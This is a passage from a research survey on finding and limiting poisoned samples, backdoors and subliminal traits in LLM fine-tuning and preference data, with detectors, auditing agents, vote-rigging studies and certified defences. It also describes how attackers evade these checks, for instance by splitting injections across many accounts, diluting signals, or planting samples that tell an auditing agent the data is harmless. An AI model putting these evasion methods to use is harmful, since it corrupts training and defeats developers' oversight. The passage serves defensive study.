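$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big).$$

A meaningless string inserted into a question raises this number, while a trigger written as fluent text may not. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tests the filter on training data that contains injected samples and that attackers offer as a way to improve benchmark scores. With a false-positive limit of 5%, the filter caught 2.8% of the injected samples for MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and none of those with triggers based on meaning. Flagging 5% of all samples at random would have caught about 5% of the injected ones. The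 injected inputs were more predictable than the clean ones.

The same thing happened with a filter that looked for high loss on the answers. After two passes through the poisoned data, the model had learned the injected answers better than the clean ones, so the filter ranked nearly all the samples in the wrong order. A filter for unusually low loss would have separated the injected samples from the clean ones almost perfectly. But a developer would have to know whether to look for high or low loss, and train on the suspect data first.

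*Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports a similar problem detecting injected reasoning traces, the worked steps that some models learn to write before an answer. In a test with 100 injected and 100 clean traces, a perplexity threshold removed 15% of the injected traces and 18% of the clean ones.

Safety classifiers look for harmful content, so they miss attacks whose samples are harmless when read one at a time. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) hid 10 samples among 990 from HelpSteer, a public dataset. The 10 samples trained the model to adopt an "absolutely obedient" persona. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of them, although it flags 10.75% of HelpSteer, including a passage about the nature of death.

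Language-model judges can check for more than harmfulness, but they have done little better. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* tests three detectors of unusual text and a judge that rates each sample's relevance, safety, confidentiality and adherence to safeguards. Most configurations found no injected samples, because these read like ordinary answers on the topic. Judges also failed to distinguish poisoned reasoning traces from clean ones in *Thought-Transfer*, and the judge that screened steering texts flagged only 1.8% of the poisoned ones.

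None of these filters can detect a swapped preference label, because the swap doesn't change either answer. A developer could flag every pair where the label disagrees with a trusted reward model. But Rando and Tramèr's clean reward model agreed with the annotators on only 73% of test pairs. At that rate, the check would flag about 73 of 100 swapped pairs and about 27,000 of the honest ones.

### Clusters in activations and gradients

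Other detectors look at how a model processes a sample. Activation clustering and spectral signatures, two influential methods for classifiers from 2018 and 2019, rely on samples with the same trigger producing similar activations. Activation clustering looks for a separate group of samples, while spectral signatures finds the direction in which the activations vary most and flags the samples furthest along it.

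Both become harder to use when injected samples are rare. Suppose the clean activations have a variance of 1 in every direction, and a share $\varepsilon$ of the samples is injected and shifted by a distance $s$ in one direction. The variance in that direction becomes

$$1+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)s^2.$$

With a shift of 5 and a poison rate of 10%, the variance is 3.25, which stands out. At 0.1% it is 1.025, and ordinary differences in topic or style would easily hide the poison's effect. A classifier's developer can search one label at a time, which makes mislabelled samples easier to spot, but open-ended answers have no labels.

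Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, avoid clustering by scoring each sample separately. They calculate how training on the sample would change the model's final layer, which turns activations into token probabilities. This change is a matrix, and its singular values measure how strongly it acts in each of its main directions. After scaling the 16 largest values so that they add up to 1, they compute

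$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j.$$

The score is 0 if the whole change lies in one direction and 1 if it is spread evenly over all 16 directions. An even spread over two gives 0.25. Zhao and colleagues expect injected samples to score higher, because the model must learn the trigger and its response as well as the ordinary task. If the distribution of scores has two clear peaks, the program sets its threshold at the low point between them. Otherwise, it sets the threshold at 0.7.

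The tests used Llama 2 7B, four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, including text rewritten in the style of the Bible. The method found all the injected samples at every poison rate from 1% to 90%. It took 20 to 50 milliseconds per sample, so 100,000 samples would take between 30 and 90 minutes. An older filter that removes surprising words left attack success rates above 80% in 11 of the 16 combinations of dataset and trigger.

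Every injected answer in this test ended with the same invitation to click a malicious link, so the method may be detecting that ending more than the backdoor. A search for repeated phrases could have found the ending too. Zhao and colleagues tested only SFT data, so the results may not apply to swapped preference labels.

The false-positive rate also varied widely. On datasets with no injected samples, the method wrongly flagged 0.06% of the samples in two cases and 10.6% in another. Two clustering methods did worse. CUBE, which clusters activations, discarded 27% of clean samples on average, and GraCeFul, which clusters gradients, discarded 21%.

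The next table applies these results to the running example, assuming that each method would perform as well on those pairs as it did in its own test. This assumption is optimistic for the last three rows because Zhao and colleagues tested no poison rate below 1%.

| Method | Injected samples found | Clean samples flagged | Flags in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High perplexity, MMLU data | 2.8% | Up to 5% | About 3 injected, up to 4,995 clean |
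| High perplexity, reasoning traces | 15% | 18% | 15 injected, 17,982 clean |
| Moderation service, HelpSteer with 10 injected samples | 0% | 10.75% | None injected, about 10,700 clean |
| Clustered activations (CUBE) | 98–100% | 27% on average | At least 98 injected, about 26,600 clean |
| Clustered gradients (GraCeFul) | 89–100% | 21% on average | At least 89 injected, about 20,600 clean |
| Spread of each gradient (Zhao and colleagues) | 100% | 0.06–10.6% | 100 injected, 60 to 10,600 clean |

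### Working back from a behaviour

Influence estimates start from an unwanted behaviour and look for the samples that caused it. If $\phi$ measures the behaviour, the influence of a training sample $z$ is

$$I(z) = -\nabla\phi^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z).$$

Here $\nabla\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on that sample, $\nabla\phi$ is the direction in which changing the model's weights most increases the behaviour, and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. A large positive value means that giving the sample more weight in training should strengthen the behaviour. For a large model, $H$ is too big to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it.

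Inspecting the samples works best once someone has seen the behaviour they cause. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) injected a trigger into about 250 samples of a 5,000-sample dataset (5%), then searched for them starting from a prompt that activates the backdoor. Its method, which uses gradients of the model's internal representations, found the injected samples with nearly 100% precision. Ordinary gradient methods did poorly because the clean and injected samples were so similar. A developer screening a new delivery doesn't know the trigger, and so has no such prompt to start from.

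Even with an example of the behaviour, influence estimates can pick out samples that only share its vocabulary. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) show this in *Concept Influence* with a fine-tuned model's violent answer to a question about revenge, which also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. The standard estimate mostly picked out training data on legal terms, tax relief and even cooking. When they replaced the single answer with a direction inside the model that represents a trait, such as "evil", the results became more relevant.

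A trait direction is computed the same way as a steering vector. For each trait, *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) pairs each of five instructions that encourage it and five that discourage it with 30 questions, which gives 150 activations on each side. Anyone who injects samples into those contrasting texts could weaken the detector, just as they could weaken a steering vector.

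Anthropic's persona-vector work (2025) uses such directions to screen data before training. As Kowal and colleagues describe it, the score for a prompt $x$ with answer $y$ is

$$v^{\top}\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big],$$

where $v$ is the trait direction, $a$ is the activation, and $y'$ is the answer that the model would give without further training. A high score means that the sample would push the model towards the trait. A faster version leaves out $y'$ and takes only $v^{\top}a(x,y)$. For 1,000 samples, the fast version took 57 seconds, the full version 142, and an influence estimate 1,161 even without the time needed to approximate $H$. At that speed, 100,000 samples would take about 1.6, 4 and 32 hours.

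Kowal and colleagues compared these methods on four datasets in which half of the samples were bad, such as dangerous medical advice or insecure code. Removing the highest-scoring samples reduced the unwanted trait in every case. The projections worked well when the bad samples openly resembled the trait. Training on wrong answers to maths problems also made the model more "evil", but the fast version of the projections sometimes failed completely on those samples. Influence estimates were more reliable on them. The 50% poison rate is 500 times the rate in the running example, so the results are weak evidence about finding 100 samples in 100,000.

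A more realistic test used OpenAssistant, a dataset in which about 2–3% of the samples are toxic. Training on all the English samples raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% with the safest scores from the fast projection gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. A developer who can do without most of a dataset therefore doesn't need to identify every bad sample. However, these toxic samples came from ordinary contributors, and an attacker could write injected samples that score as safe.

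Projection can find only traits the developer thought to look for. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) tested whether eight trait directions could identify which of two sets of training texts was associated with misalignment. Both sets taught the same false facts, but in different ways. Three directions showed almost no difference between the sets, and those for "evil" and callousness pointed towards the wrong one. Only the sycophancy direction gave a consistent signal, and it was hard to interpret.

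In one small experiment, Kowal and colleagues found backdoor samples without knowing the trigger. They compared the internal features of a 33-million-parameter model before and after training on the poisoned data, then used the new features to rank the samples. The ranking had an average precision of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. The method also requires training on the suspect data first, and nobody has shown that it works equally well in a large model.

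### Samples with nothing harmful in them

In some cases an inspector could read every sample carefully and still find nothing. The clearest example is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. They told a teacher model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a student model on the lists. The student came to prefer owls, although no list mentioned them. Number lists also transmitted the German-speaking backdoor in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues.

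The effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same model. Cloud and colleagues proved that, in that case, a small enough training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. Whether the effect also occurs between different models is less clear. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports subliminal learning in seven further tasks. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) cites other work in which a hidden preference passed through binary preference labels, which is relevant to the running example.

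Strict filtering of the text doesn't prevent this. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher with a favourite animal paraphrased ordinary text, and filters kept only the faithful paraphrases. Students trained on them chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often when the text was unrelated to the animal, and 18.1 points more often when it openly contradicted the teacher's preference. For eagles, the increases were 11.1 and 12.8 points. If developers use a model to rewrite contributed samples, a compromised model could therefore add a hidden trait while preserving the meaning. The results don't show whether a clean model's paraphrases would remove a trait that is already there.

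Weckbecker and colleagues tested whether influence estimates could find the samples responsible for a student's preference for an animal. They used three animals with each of three models and trained every student ten times. The method worked well for Qwen2.5-3B and dogs. The highest-scoring 30% of samples had as much effect as the full dataset, and removing enough high-scoring samples brought the preference below its original level. The method worked less well for elephants, and with Olmo 3 7B the scores for whole samples were almost useless for every animal except dogs.

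Scoring single tokens was more reliable, because the hidden signal lies mostly in a few tokens scattered across many samples. The best method is to train several teachers with different favourite animals and find the tokens where their outputs diverge. A developer can then exclude those tokens from the training loss and keep the rest of each sample. These methods require the developer to know which preference to look for or to have comparison teachers, and a real attacker is unlikely to supply either.

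Egan and colleagues tried to remove that assumption. They fine-tune one base model separately on several datasets from the same teacher, and record how the weights change each time. A skill such as programming should change the weights by very different amounts in different datasets, while a hidden trait should change them by about the same amount in all of them. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change and $S$ describes how the changes vary between datasets, the estimated trait direction is

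$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}.$$

Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ roughly divides the average change in each direction by its variance. For example, a skill with an average change of 10 and a variance of 25 gets a value of 0.4, while a trait with an average change of 1 and a variance of 0.01 gets 100. The developer can then exaggerate the direction to see how it affects the model's answers, or remove it.

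The method recovered hidden animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B without having them specified in advance, and removing them hardly affected the model's performance on the tasks. But it always returns some direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so somebody has to interpret the result. It also tests the teacher model and can't pick out a few bad samples in data from many contributors. To use it, a developer needs provenance records that show which datasets came from which model.

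### AI agents as auditors

An AI agent can combine several of these checks and follow up on anything suspicious. Egler and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 access to a fine-tuning dataset and to the model before and after training. The agent could read samples, question both versions of the model, write code and run a set of 330 harmful prompts, which it could adapt to a suspected trigger or cipher. It then scored the fine-tuning job's risk from 0 to 10.

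Egler and colleagues tested the agent on eight attacks and five harmless fine-tuning jobs, with 20 audits of each. With all the tools available and scores of 9 or 10 counted as detections, the agent caught 56.2% of the attacks with a false-positive rate of 1%. It could explain many of the attacks it caught. In one, the training data contained a cipher. The agent learned the cipher from a few samples, used it to ask the model how to make a bomb, and decoded the harmful reply.

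The 1% false positive rate is uncertain because it represents one of only 100 audits of harmless jobs, and all 100 involved the same five models. If the developer allowed no false positives, the detection rate fell to 6.2% with all the tools but was 45.3% with a smaller set. Some false positives had a reasonable basis. For example, a model fine-tuned on harmless text in Kashmiri sometimes stopped refusing harmful requests.

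The hidden set of 10 injected samples is the closest test to the running example. Those 10 samples, repeated over ten passes, were enough to compromise GPT-4.1, so a detector that misses 10 injected samples could still let an attack succeed. The agent had trouble finding them because it read one sample at a time. An audit with access to the data and both models lasted about 24 turns. If the agent read a random sample on every turn, it would have a 21% chance of seeing at least one of the 10 among 1,000, but only a 2.4% chance of seeing at least one of the 100 among 100,000.

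Egler and colleagues solved this by having a cheaper model read the whole dataset in blocks of 100 samples and copy out anything suspicious, which allowed the agent to find the hidden samples. This depends on the cheaper model recognising them, which would be much harder with swapped labels. Subliminal data remained the hardest to detect. When the agent did flag it, it often did so because the prompts were worded like a jailbreak.

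An audit with the basic tools cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning. Running ten audits and having another agent review them raised detection without false positives from 5.6% to 49.4%, using only the data and the two models. The ten audits and the review would still probably cost less than a tenth as much as the fine-tuning.

### Attackers who know the defence, and the need for clean data

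A public detection method also helps attackers, who can test their samples against it before submitting them. Zhao and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew how their method worked and diluted the suspicious signal with ordinary text in the prompts and answers. The method still found every injected sample. But the answers kept the same malicious ending, and the attacker didn't directly search for samples with low scores. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such a search might succeed, so they claim robustness only against the attack they tested.

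Egler and colleagues tried to distract their auditing agent and failed, but they warn that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed, for instance by including samples that tell the agent the dataset is harmless. Both Kowal and colleagues and Weckbecker and colleagues tested influence estimates on datasets that nobody had designed to evade those estimates.

Many of the methods also need something that the developer already trusts:

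| Method | What the developer needs first |
|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Clean samples for setting the threshold |
| Comparison with a reference model | A model without the backdoor |
| Spread of each gradient | No clean samples, but a fallback threshold chosen from earlier tests |
| Influence estimate | An example of the unwanted behaviour |
| Projection | A named trait and trustworthy contrasting texts |
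| Diverging tokens | Comparison teachers with other traits |
| Auditing agent | The model from before fine-tuning, assumed to be harmless |

*Cordyceps* (2026) uses 500 clean samples to set the threshold for a filter that looks for surprising words. If a developer used 500 random pairs from the running example instead, there would be a 39% chance that at least one was injected. A single injected pair would barely change the threshold, though, because 5% of the set exceeds it.

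*Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) compares each sample's answer with one from a reference model, then takes the answers that disagree and clusters them by the words they contain. It reports high detection rates on two translation datasets and one question-answering dataset, each with 2% of its samples poisoned. But if the reference model had trained on the same poisoned public dataset, it could give the attacker's answer whenever the trigger appeared. The two answers would then agree, so the filter would treat the injected sample as clean.

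## How can grouping samples by contributor expose or limit an attack?

A detector that is nearly useless on single samples can become reliable when a developer adds up its flags for each contributor. In the running example, 2,000 accounts supplied 50 preference pairs each, and all 100 injected pairs came from two of them. The detector finds 90% of injected pairs and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, so only 8% of its flags are correct. For an account with $n$ pairs, of which $m$ are injected, the expected number of flags is

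$$E = 0.9\,m + 0.01\,(n-m).$$

An honest account averages 0.5 flags and a hostile one averages 45. If the developer investigates every account with at least 5 flags, it will find both hostile accounts and, on average, about 0.3 honest ones.

Grouping helps even a much worse detector. One that finds 20% of injected pairs and flags 5% of clean ones would flag 20 injected pairs and about 5,000 clean ones. Honest accounts would average 2.5 flags each, and hostile accounts 10. If the developer suspected accounts with at least 10 flags, each hostile account would have a 56% chance of being caught, and about 0.3 honest ones would again be suspected. But grouping can't help a detector that finds nothing, as was the case for most of the filters in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*.

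An attacker can evade this count by splitting the same 100 injected pairs among more accounts. The table shows the results with the better detector and a threshold of 5 flags.

| Hostile accounts | Injected pairs in each | Expected flags in each | Chance that each reaches 5 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 45 | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.4 | Over 99.9% |
| 20 | 5 | 5.0 | 72% |
| 50 | 2 | 2.3 | 1% |
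| 100 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.1% |

With 100 hostile accounts, lowering the threshold to 2 flags would catch about 36 of them, along with 170 honest ones. Removing all of these accounts would delete 10,300 pairs, of which only about 36 were injected. The developer would do better to ignore the accounts and discard only the flagged pairs. The counts are the same when an intruder swaps one label from each of 100 honest contributors.

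Grouping works again if something connects the accounts. Suppose login records show that 100 accounts share a few devices, and together those accounts supplied 5,000 pairs. If none were injected, the pairs should produce about 50 flags, give or take 7. If each account injected one pair, they would produce about 139. Payment records might not reveal the connection, because the owner of a rented account may receive the money and pass on a share.

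### Known answers and agreement

A vendor can also test contributors directly by hiding pairs among their tasks for which it already knows the better answer. If 5 of an annotator's 50 pairs are tests, someone who reverses every label will fail all five. Someone who reverses 5 of the 50 labels at random has a 42% chance of failing at least one test, about the same as an honest annotator who gets one answer in ten wrong. An attacker who reverses labels only when a certain phrase appears will pass every test that doesn't contain the phrase.

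When nobody knows the right answer, the vendor can check how often an annotator agrees with others who labelled the same pairs. But honest annotators often disagree too. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) cites agreement rates of 76% among annotators whom OpenAI selected for an early model and 63% among Anthropic's annotators.

At the lower rate, an honest annotator would agree with a colleague on about 31.5 of 50 pairs, give or take 3.4. Someone who reversed every label would agree on only 18.5, which is suspicious, but someone who reversed 5 labels would agree on 30.2, well within the normal range. At OpenAI's rate, reversing 5 labels would lower the expected agreement from 38 pairs to 35.4, which is also within the normal variation of about 3. Agreement checks therefore catch only contributors who mislabel much of their work.

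### Estimating how carefully users choose

Neither check suits a chatbot's ordinary users. The company doesn't choose their questions and can't require them to judge the same answers twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a different test for users who are shown two answers. The company generates one answer with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one, then records how often each user prefers the stronger model's answer. If attentive users do so with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ does so with probability

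$$\tfrac12 + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac12\right).$$

A user with $\eta = 1$ chooses carefully every time, and one with $\eta = 0$ chooses at random. Cai and Li alternate between estimating each user's attentiveness and estimating how attentiveness varies across all users, until the estimates converge. The calculation uses only the choices, so nobody has to read the conversations.

They tested this on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. A reward model made the attentive choices, and the rest were random. They then used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, either on all the data or on data from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. For each version, they counted how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

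| Attentive users' preference for the stronger model | All users | Filtered by estimated attentiveness | Filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% (both answers from the same model) | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the same model wrote both answers, the method could not recognise careless users. A large gap between the models makes careless users easier to recognise, but DPO may then also pass on the stronger model's sycophancy, as happened with Olmo 3.

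The simulated users were careless rather than hostile. An attacker who reversed every choice would look careless and be filtered out. But an attacker who chose carefully and then reversed a share $s$ of their choices would appear to have an attentiveness of $1-2s$, or 0.8 if they reversed 10%. This attacker would seem more attentive than the average user in the table, who scored 0.75.

### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

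*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) studies users who deliberately cast misleading votes. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes rank models rather than train them, but the site calculates its scores with the same equation as a reward model, so the attack and defences are relevant to preference data.

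The simplest attack is to recognise one model's answers and always vote for it. This is slow because the site has more than 190 models, and each appears in only about 1% of comparisons. In earlier work, moving up a single place took more than 10,000 votes. Min and colleagues made the attack more efficient by using every comparison. All the scores come from one calculation, so a vote between two other models can also change the target's rank.

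They tested this in a simulation based on about 1.7 million past votes, without casting any on the real site. They report that hundreds of rigged votes can improve a model's ranking. In their main comparison, 20,000 rigged votes, about 1.3% of the votes already counted, raised the target model by about 10 places, compared with 4 for the simpler attack.

They also tried three defences:

- *Suspending accounts that keep giving the same response.* This removed 80% of the gain from a simple attack that abstained whenever the target was absent, even when the site waited for 100 identical responses in a row. An attacker can avoid it by varying the responses.
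- *Looking for accounts whose votes differ from normal voting.* This caught one of the two efficient attacks until the attacker made about 20% of the votes normal ones. Detection then fell to 20%, and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. The other efficient attack was hard to detect even without this disguise.
- *Discarding votes that contradict past results.* This doesn't depend on identifying accounts. In the strictest version, the site ignored a vote for the weaker model if the stronger one had an expected win rate above 70%. The target still rose by 6 or 7 places.

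The last defence also discards honest votes. If a model should win 75% of the time, a quarter of honest votes go to its opponent, and this filter removes all of them, so the stronger model would appear never to lose. A developer who filtered preference pairs this way would also remove honest evidence that a reward model was wrong.

### Caps, waiting periods and quarantine

A cap on contributions per account can limit an attack even if the developer doesn't recognise the attacker. An attacker needs at least $N/c$ accounts to inject $N$ samples under a cap of $c$ per account. With a cap of 50, the 212 swapped labels that misled Rando and Tramèr's reward model would take 5 accounts, and the roughly 2,100 that reliably affected the language model would take 42. A cap of 5 would raise these numbers to 43 and 420, but the vendor would need 20,000 contributors to collect 100,000 pairs. Chatbot Arena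 can limit daily votes from one internet address, which is a serious obstacle to an attack that needs 10,000 votes but a much smaller obstacle to one that needs only hundreds.

Capping each account's samples on a sensitive topic excludes less honest data than capping its samples overall. If all the injected pairs are among the 2,000 about dangerous requests, the average account supplies one such pair and each hostile account supplies 50. A limit of 5 per account on that topic would let in only 10 injected pairs. It would also restrict honest specialists, and the developer would have to guess the attacker's topic.

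A vendor can make new accounts less useful to an attacker by holding back their samples until the contributor has built up a record of good work. This waiting period should discourage someone from opening dozens of accounts for one attack, but it won't stop a patient attacker or someone who rents an established account. How much protection it gives in practice is unknown.

Once a reviewer confirms that one sample is injected, the developer can quarantine everything connected to it. In the earlier example, reviewers read a tenth of the delivery and recognised 2% of the injected pairs they read, so on average they would find only 0.2 of the 100 injected pairs. For each hostile account, they have a 9.5% chance of catching at least one pair. If the developer quarantined the whole account after every catch, that would remove an average of 9.5 injected pairs for the same amount of reading.

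Which other samples the developer should quarantine depends on how the attacker tampered with the confirmed one. If an intruder altered one of the 50 labels from each of 100 honest accounts, quarantining an account would remove 49 good pairs along with the bad one. The developer should instead look for other pairs edited through the same login or script. If the confirmed sample was used as a prompt to generate more data, the developer should quarantine that data too.

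### Training with and without one source

A more direct test measures how each source affects the model. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, proposed using provenance records for this. Their method groups the data by a recorded feature, such as the device or account it came from. For each group, it trains one model with that group's data and one without. If the model trained without the group does better on trusted test data, the method discards the group.

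Another version of the method is for developers with no trusted data. It splits each source's samples between training and test data, then removes the source under examination from both. In a small simulation, removing a bad source only from the training data appeared to lower accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the test data still contained that source's wrong labels. Removing it from the test data as well raised accuracy to 93% and exposed the source.

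The experiments used support vector machines, which are small classifiers, and simulated devices. When 20% of the devices were hostile and each supplied 50 samples, the defence raised average accuracy from 62% to 73%, compared with 93% for perfect detection. When only 10% were hostile, the defence lowered accuracy from 86% to 83%. When each device supplies many samples, wrongly discarding an honest one removes a lot of good training data.

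No one seems to have published a test of this exact method on a language model. Blank and colleagues did something similar when they trained Olmo 3 on only half of its preference pairs, but they already knew which behaviour to measure. Testing 2,000 contributors would take 2,000 training runs, which would cost $240,000 at $120 each, the average for the fine-tuning jobs that Egler and colleagues audited.

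The test could also miss a backdoor, because Baracaldo and colleagues designed it for an attacker who wants to make the model less accurate overall. Colluding attackers can also evade the test. If two accounts each inject 50 samples and 50 are enough for the backdoor, removing either account leaves the backdoor working, so neither seems responsible. Baracaldo and colleagues left collusion for future work.

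### Splitting the data among many models

Partition-based training limits an attacker's influence without identifying anyone. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, developed it for image classifiers. The developer divides the dataset into separate parts, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote on every answer. An injected sample enters only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Each changed vote can take one from the winning answer and give it to the runner-up. If the winner has $V_1$ votes and the runner-up has $V_2$, then $k$ injected samples cannot change the result as long as

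$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k+1.$$

Levine and Feizi could guarantee the model's predictions for at least half of the test images, whatever the injected samples contained. The guarantee held against more than 500 injected images in a dataset of handwritten digits, but only nine in a dataset of small colour photographs.

Language models are harder to protect because they write one token at a time, and changing an early token affects everything after it. The models must either vote on every token, which is slow, or vote on whole phrases, which may split the vote among many similar wordings. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, also distinguish a guarantee that the answer won't change from a guarantee that an attacker can't produce a particular harmful answer. The second matters more when many harmless wordings are possible.

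In one experiment, researchers divided 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each. The combined models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the combined models choose a different valid tool call. That is more than the 50 to 100 samples that created many of the simple backdoors described earlier. But an answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3 seconds. Running the models at the same time would remove the delay but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but it reduced accuracy to 54% and the median number of poisoned examples an attacker would need to at least 163.

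The guarantees were much smaller for preference training, where Ghitu and Wicker divided HH-RLHF into only 20 parts. Twenty votes can protect against at most 9 altered pairs. Even then, the basic method could rule out a particular harmful first token on only 26% to 55% of prompts, depending on the model. In practice, the combined models resisted attacks far beyond this limit. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the pairs to make a model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla, the attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model and less than 6% against the combined ones. This may be partly because each model trained on only a twentieth of the data and so learned less from the injected pairs. Ghitu and Wicker still list triggered backdoors among the problems their guarantees don't solve.

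These guarantees are stated in numbers of bad samples, but provenance records could let developers state them in numbers of bad contributors. In the running example, 100 injected pairs from two accounts could reach up to 100 parts if the developer divides the pairs at random, but only two if it keeps each account's pairs together. The guarantees already assume that one bad sample controls a model's vote, so 50 in the same part do no more damage. If 20 models voted unanimously, their answer could then be protected against up to 9 hostile accounts, or 450 pairs at 50 per account. Grouping by account wouldn't help against 100 accounts with one injected pair each. It could also make the vote closer, because each model would learn from fewer people.

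The computation and data required are the main obstacle to using these methods on large models. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) notes that they can require thousands of models, all of which must run for every prediction, and thousands of times as much data. It proposes calculating limits on an attack's effect during a single training run, which in the simplest case takes about four times as much computation as ordinary training.

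### Honest people who disagree

The arithmetic at the start of this section assumes that the detector treats all honest contributors alike. Suppose it instead wrongly flags 10% of pairs from people who write in a dialect or hold unusual views. Each such contributor would then have a 57% chance of reaching 5 flags. If 40 of the 2,000 accounts belonged to such people, about 23 would come under suspicion, compared with two hostile accounts.

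Selecting annotators who agree with each other has a similar effect. Lodoen and Orchard point out that a question can have several acceptable answers, and that a narrow group of annotators can make a model reflect its own culture and values. *Like Oil and Water* finds that methods meant to improve a model's performance on minority groups run into the same conflict, because they have trouble distinguishing legitimate samples from poisoned ones.

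*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that one contributor among $k$ who exaggerates their preferences can make some existing methods perform almost arbitrarily badly. But any method that gives nobody a reason to misreport can, in the worst case, achieve at most $1/k$ of the best possible average satisfaction, or 10% with 10 contributors.

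One proposed compromise is to estimate each person's preferences separately and take the median. If five people's estimates for one feature are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 100, the mean is 21.6 but the median is 2. The median would still be 2 if the 100 were an honest opinion. The method also needs a lot of data from each person, because its protection weakens in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of labels per person. With 4,096 features and 50 labels per person, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 9. Reducing it to 0.9 would take about 5,000 labels per person.

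A developer can avoid some of this harm by treating a high number of flags as a reason to read an account's samples, not to delete them. In the example with 23 honest accounts and two hostile ones, reviewers would read 1,250 pairs instead of 100,000. They would also see each account's 50 labels together, making it easier to tell a consistent opinion from labels that reverse whenever a certain phrase appears.

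Linking several accounts to one person requires identity documents, device records or monitoring. These checks mostly burden honest workers, and they can still miss a rented account. The complaints against Outlier are about checks like these.

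## After training, can the data used be established and an injection undone?

Someone who suspects a finished model may want to know whether the developer trained it on the declared data, whether the developer also used other data, which samples caused a particular behaviour, and whether anyone can remove that behaviour. These questions need different evidence, because a developer can prove exactly which dataset it used without knowing which samples taught the model to misbehave.

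### Proving which data went into a training run

The obvious way to check which data was used is to repeat the training and compare the results. That takes as much compute as the original run, and the developer has to hand over the data. A zero-knowledge proof avoids the need to hand over the data, because it lets the developer prove a statement about private data without revealing it.

*ZKPROV* uses such proofs to connect a model to a dataset that an authority, such as a hospital, has signed. The model's provider subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned ones, which gives a list of differences $\Delta W_j$ for each layer $j$. It then derives a random-looking list $v_j$ from secret numbers tied to the signed description of the dataset, and computes

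$$B_j = \Delta W_j \cdot v_j.$$

The proof shows that the signature is valid, that $\Delta W_j$ is the difference between the two models, and that $B_j$ is correct. None of this depends on how the provider trained the model, so a provider could fine-tune on entirely different data, or add arbitrary numbers to the weights, and still compute a correct $B_j$. The paper claims that a valid proof means the signed dataset influenced the model, but its formal definition of a forgery covers only datasets that the authority never signed.

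The test used Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 800 biomedical samples. The time to produce a proof for 32 layers is 1.45 seconds in one table and 122 seconds in another. The timings for 8, 16 and 32 layers also match those for one, two and three datasets to the hundredth of a millisecond, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* proves the training itself. It covers LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices added to them. Before training, the developer publishes a hash of the starting model, the root of a hash tree of the dataset, and a hash of the training settings. For every update, a proof then shows that:

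- the samples in the batch belong to the published dataset
- the program calculated the update correctly, within a small rounding tolerance
- the update started from the weights that the previous one produced.

A program combines all these proofs into one. Since the chain is unbroken from the starting model to the final one, no undeclared sample can have entered the training. The proof does not cover the training of the starting model, which could already contain a backdoor.

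Proving each update took about 17 seconds with the smaller of two main LoRA settings and 31 seconds with the larger. One pass through 200,000 samples in batches of 64 requires 3,125 updates, which would take about 15 hours to prove at 17 seconds each. Checking the final proof took 0.18 seconds. The model's perplexity rose by 2–3% because the proofs need simplified arithmetic. The experimental setup lists the LoRA settings and hardware but not the base model, so it is hard to predict how long proving would take for any particular model.

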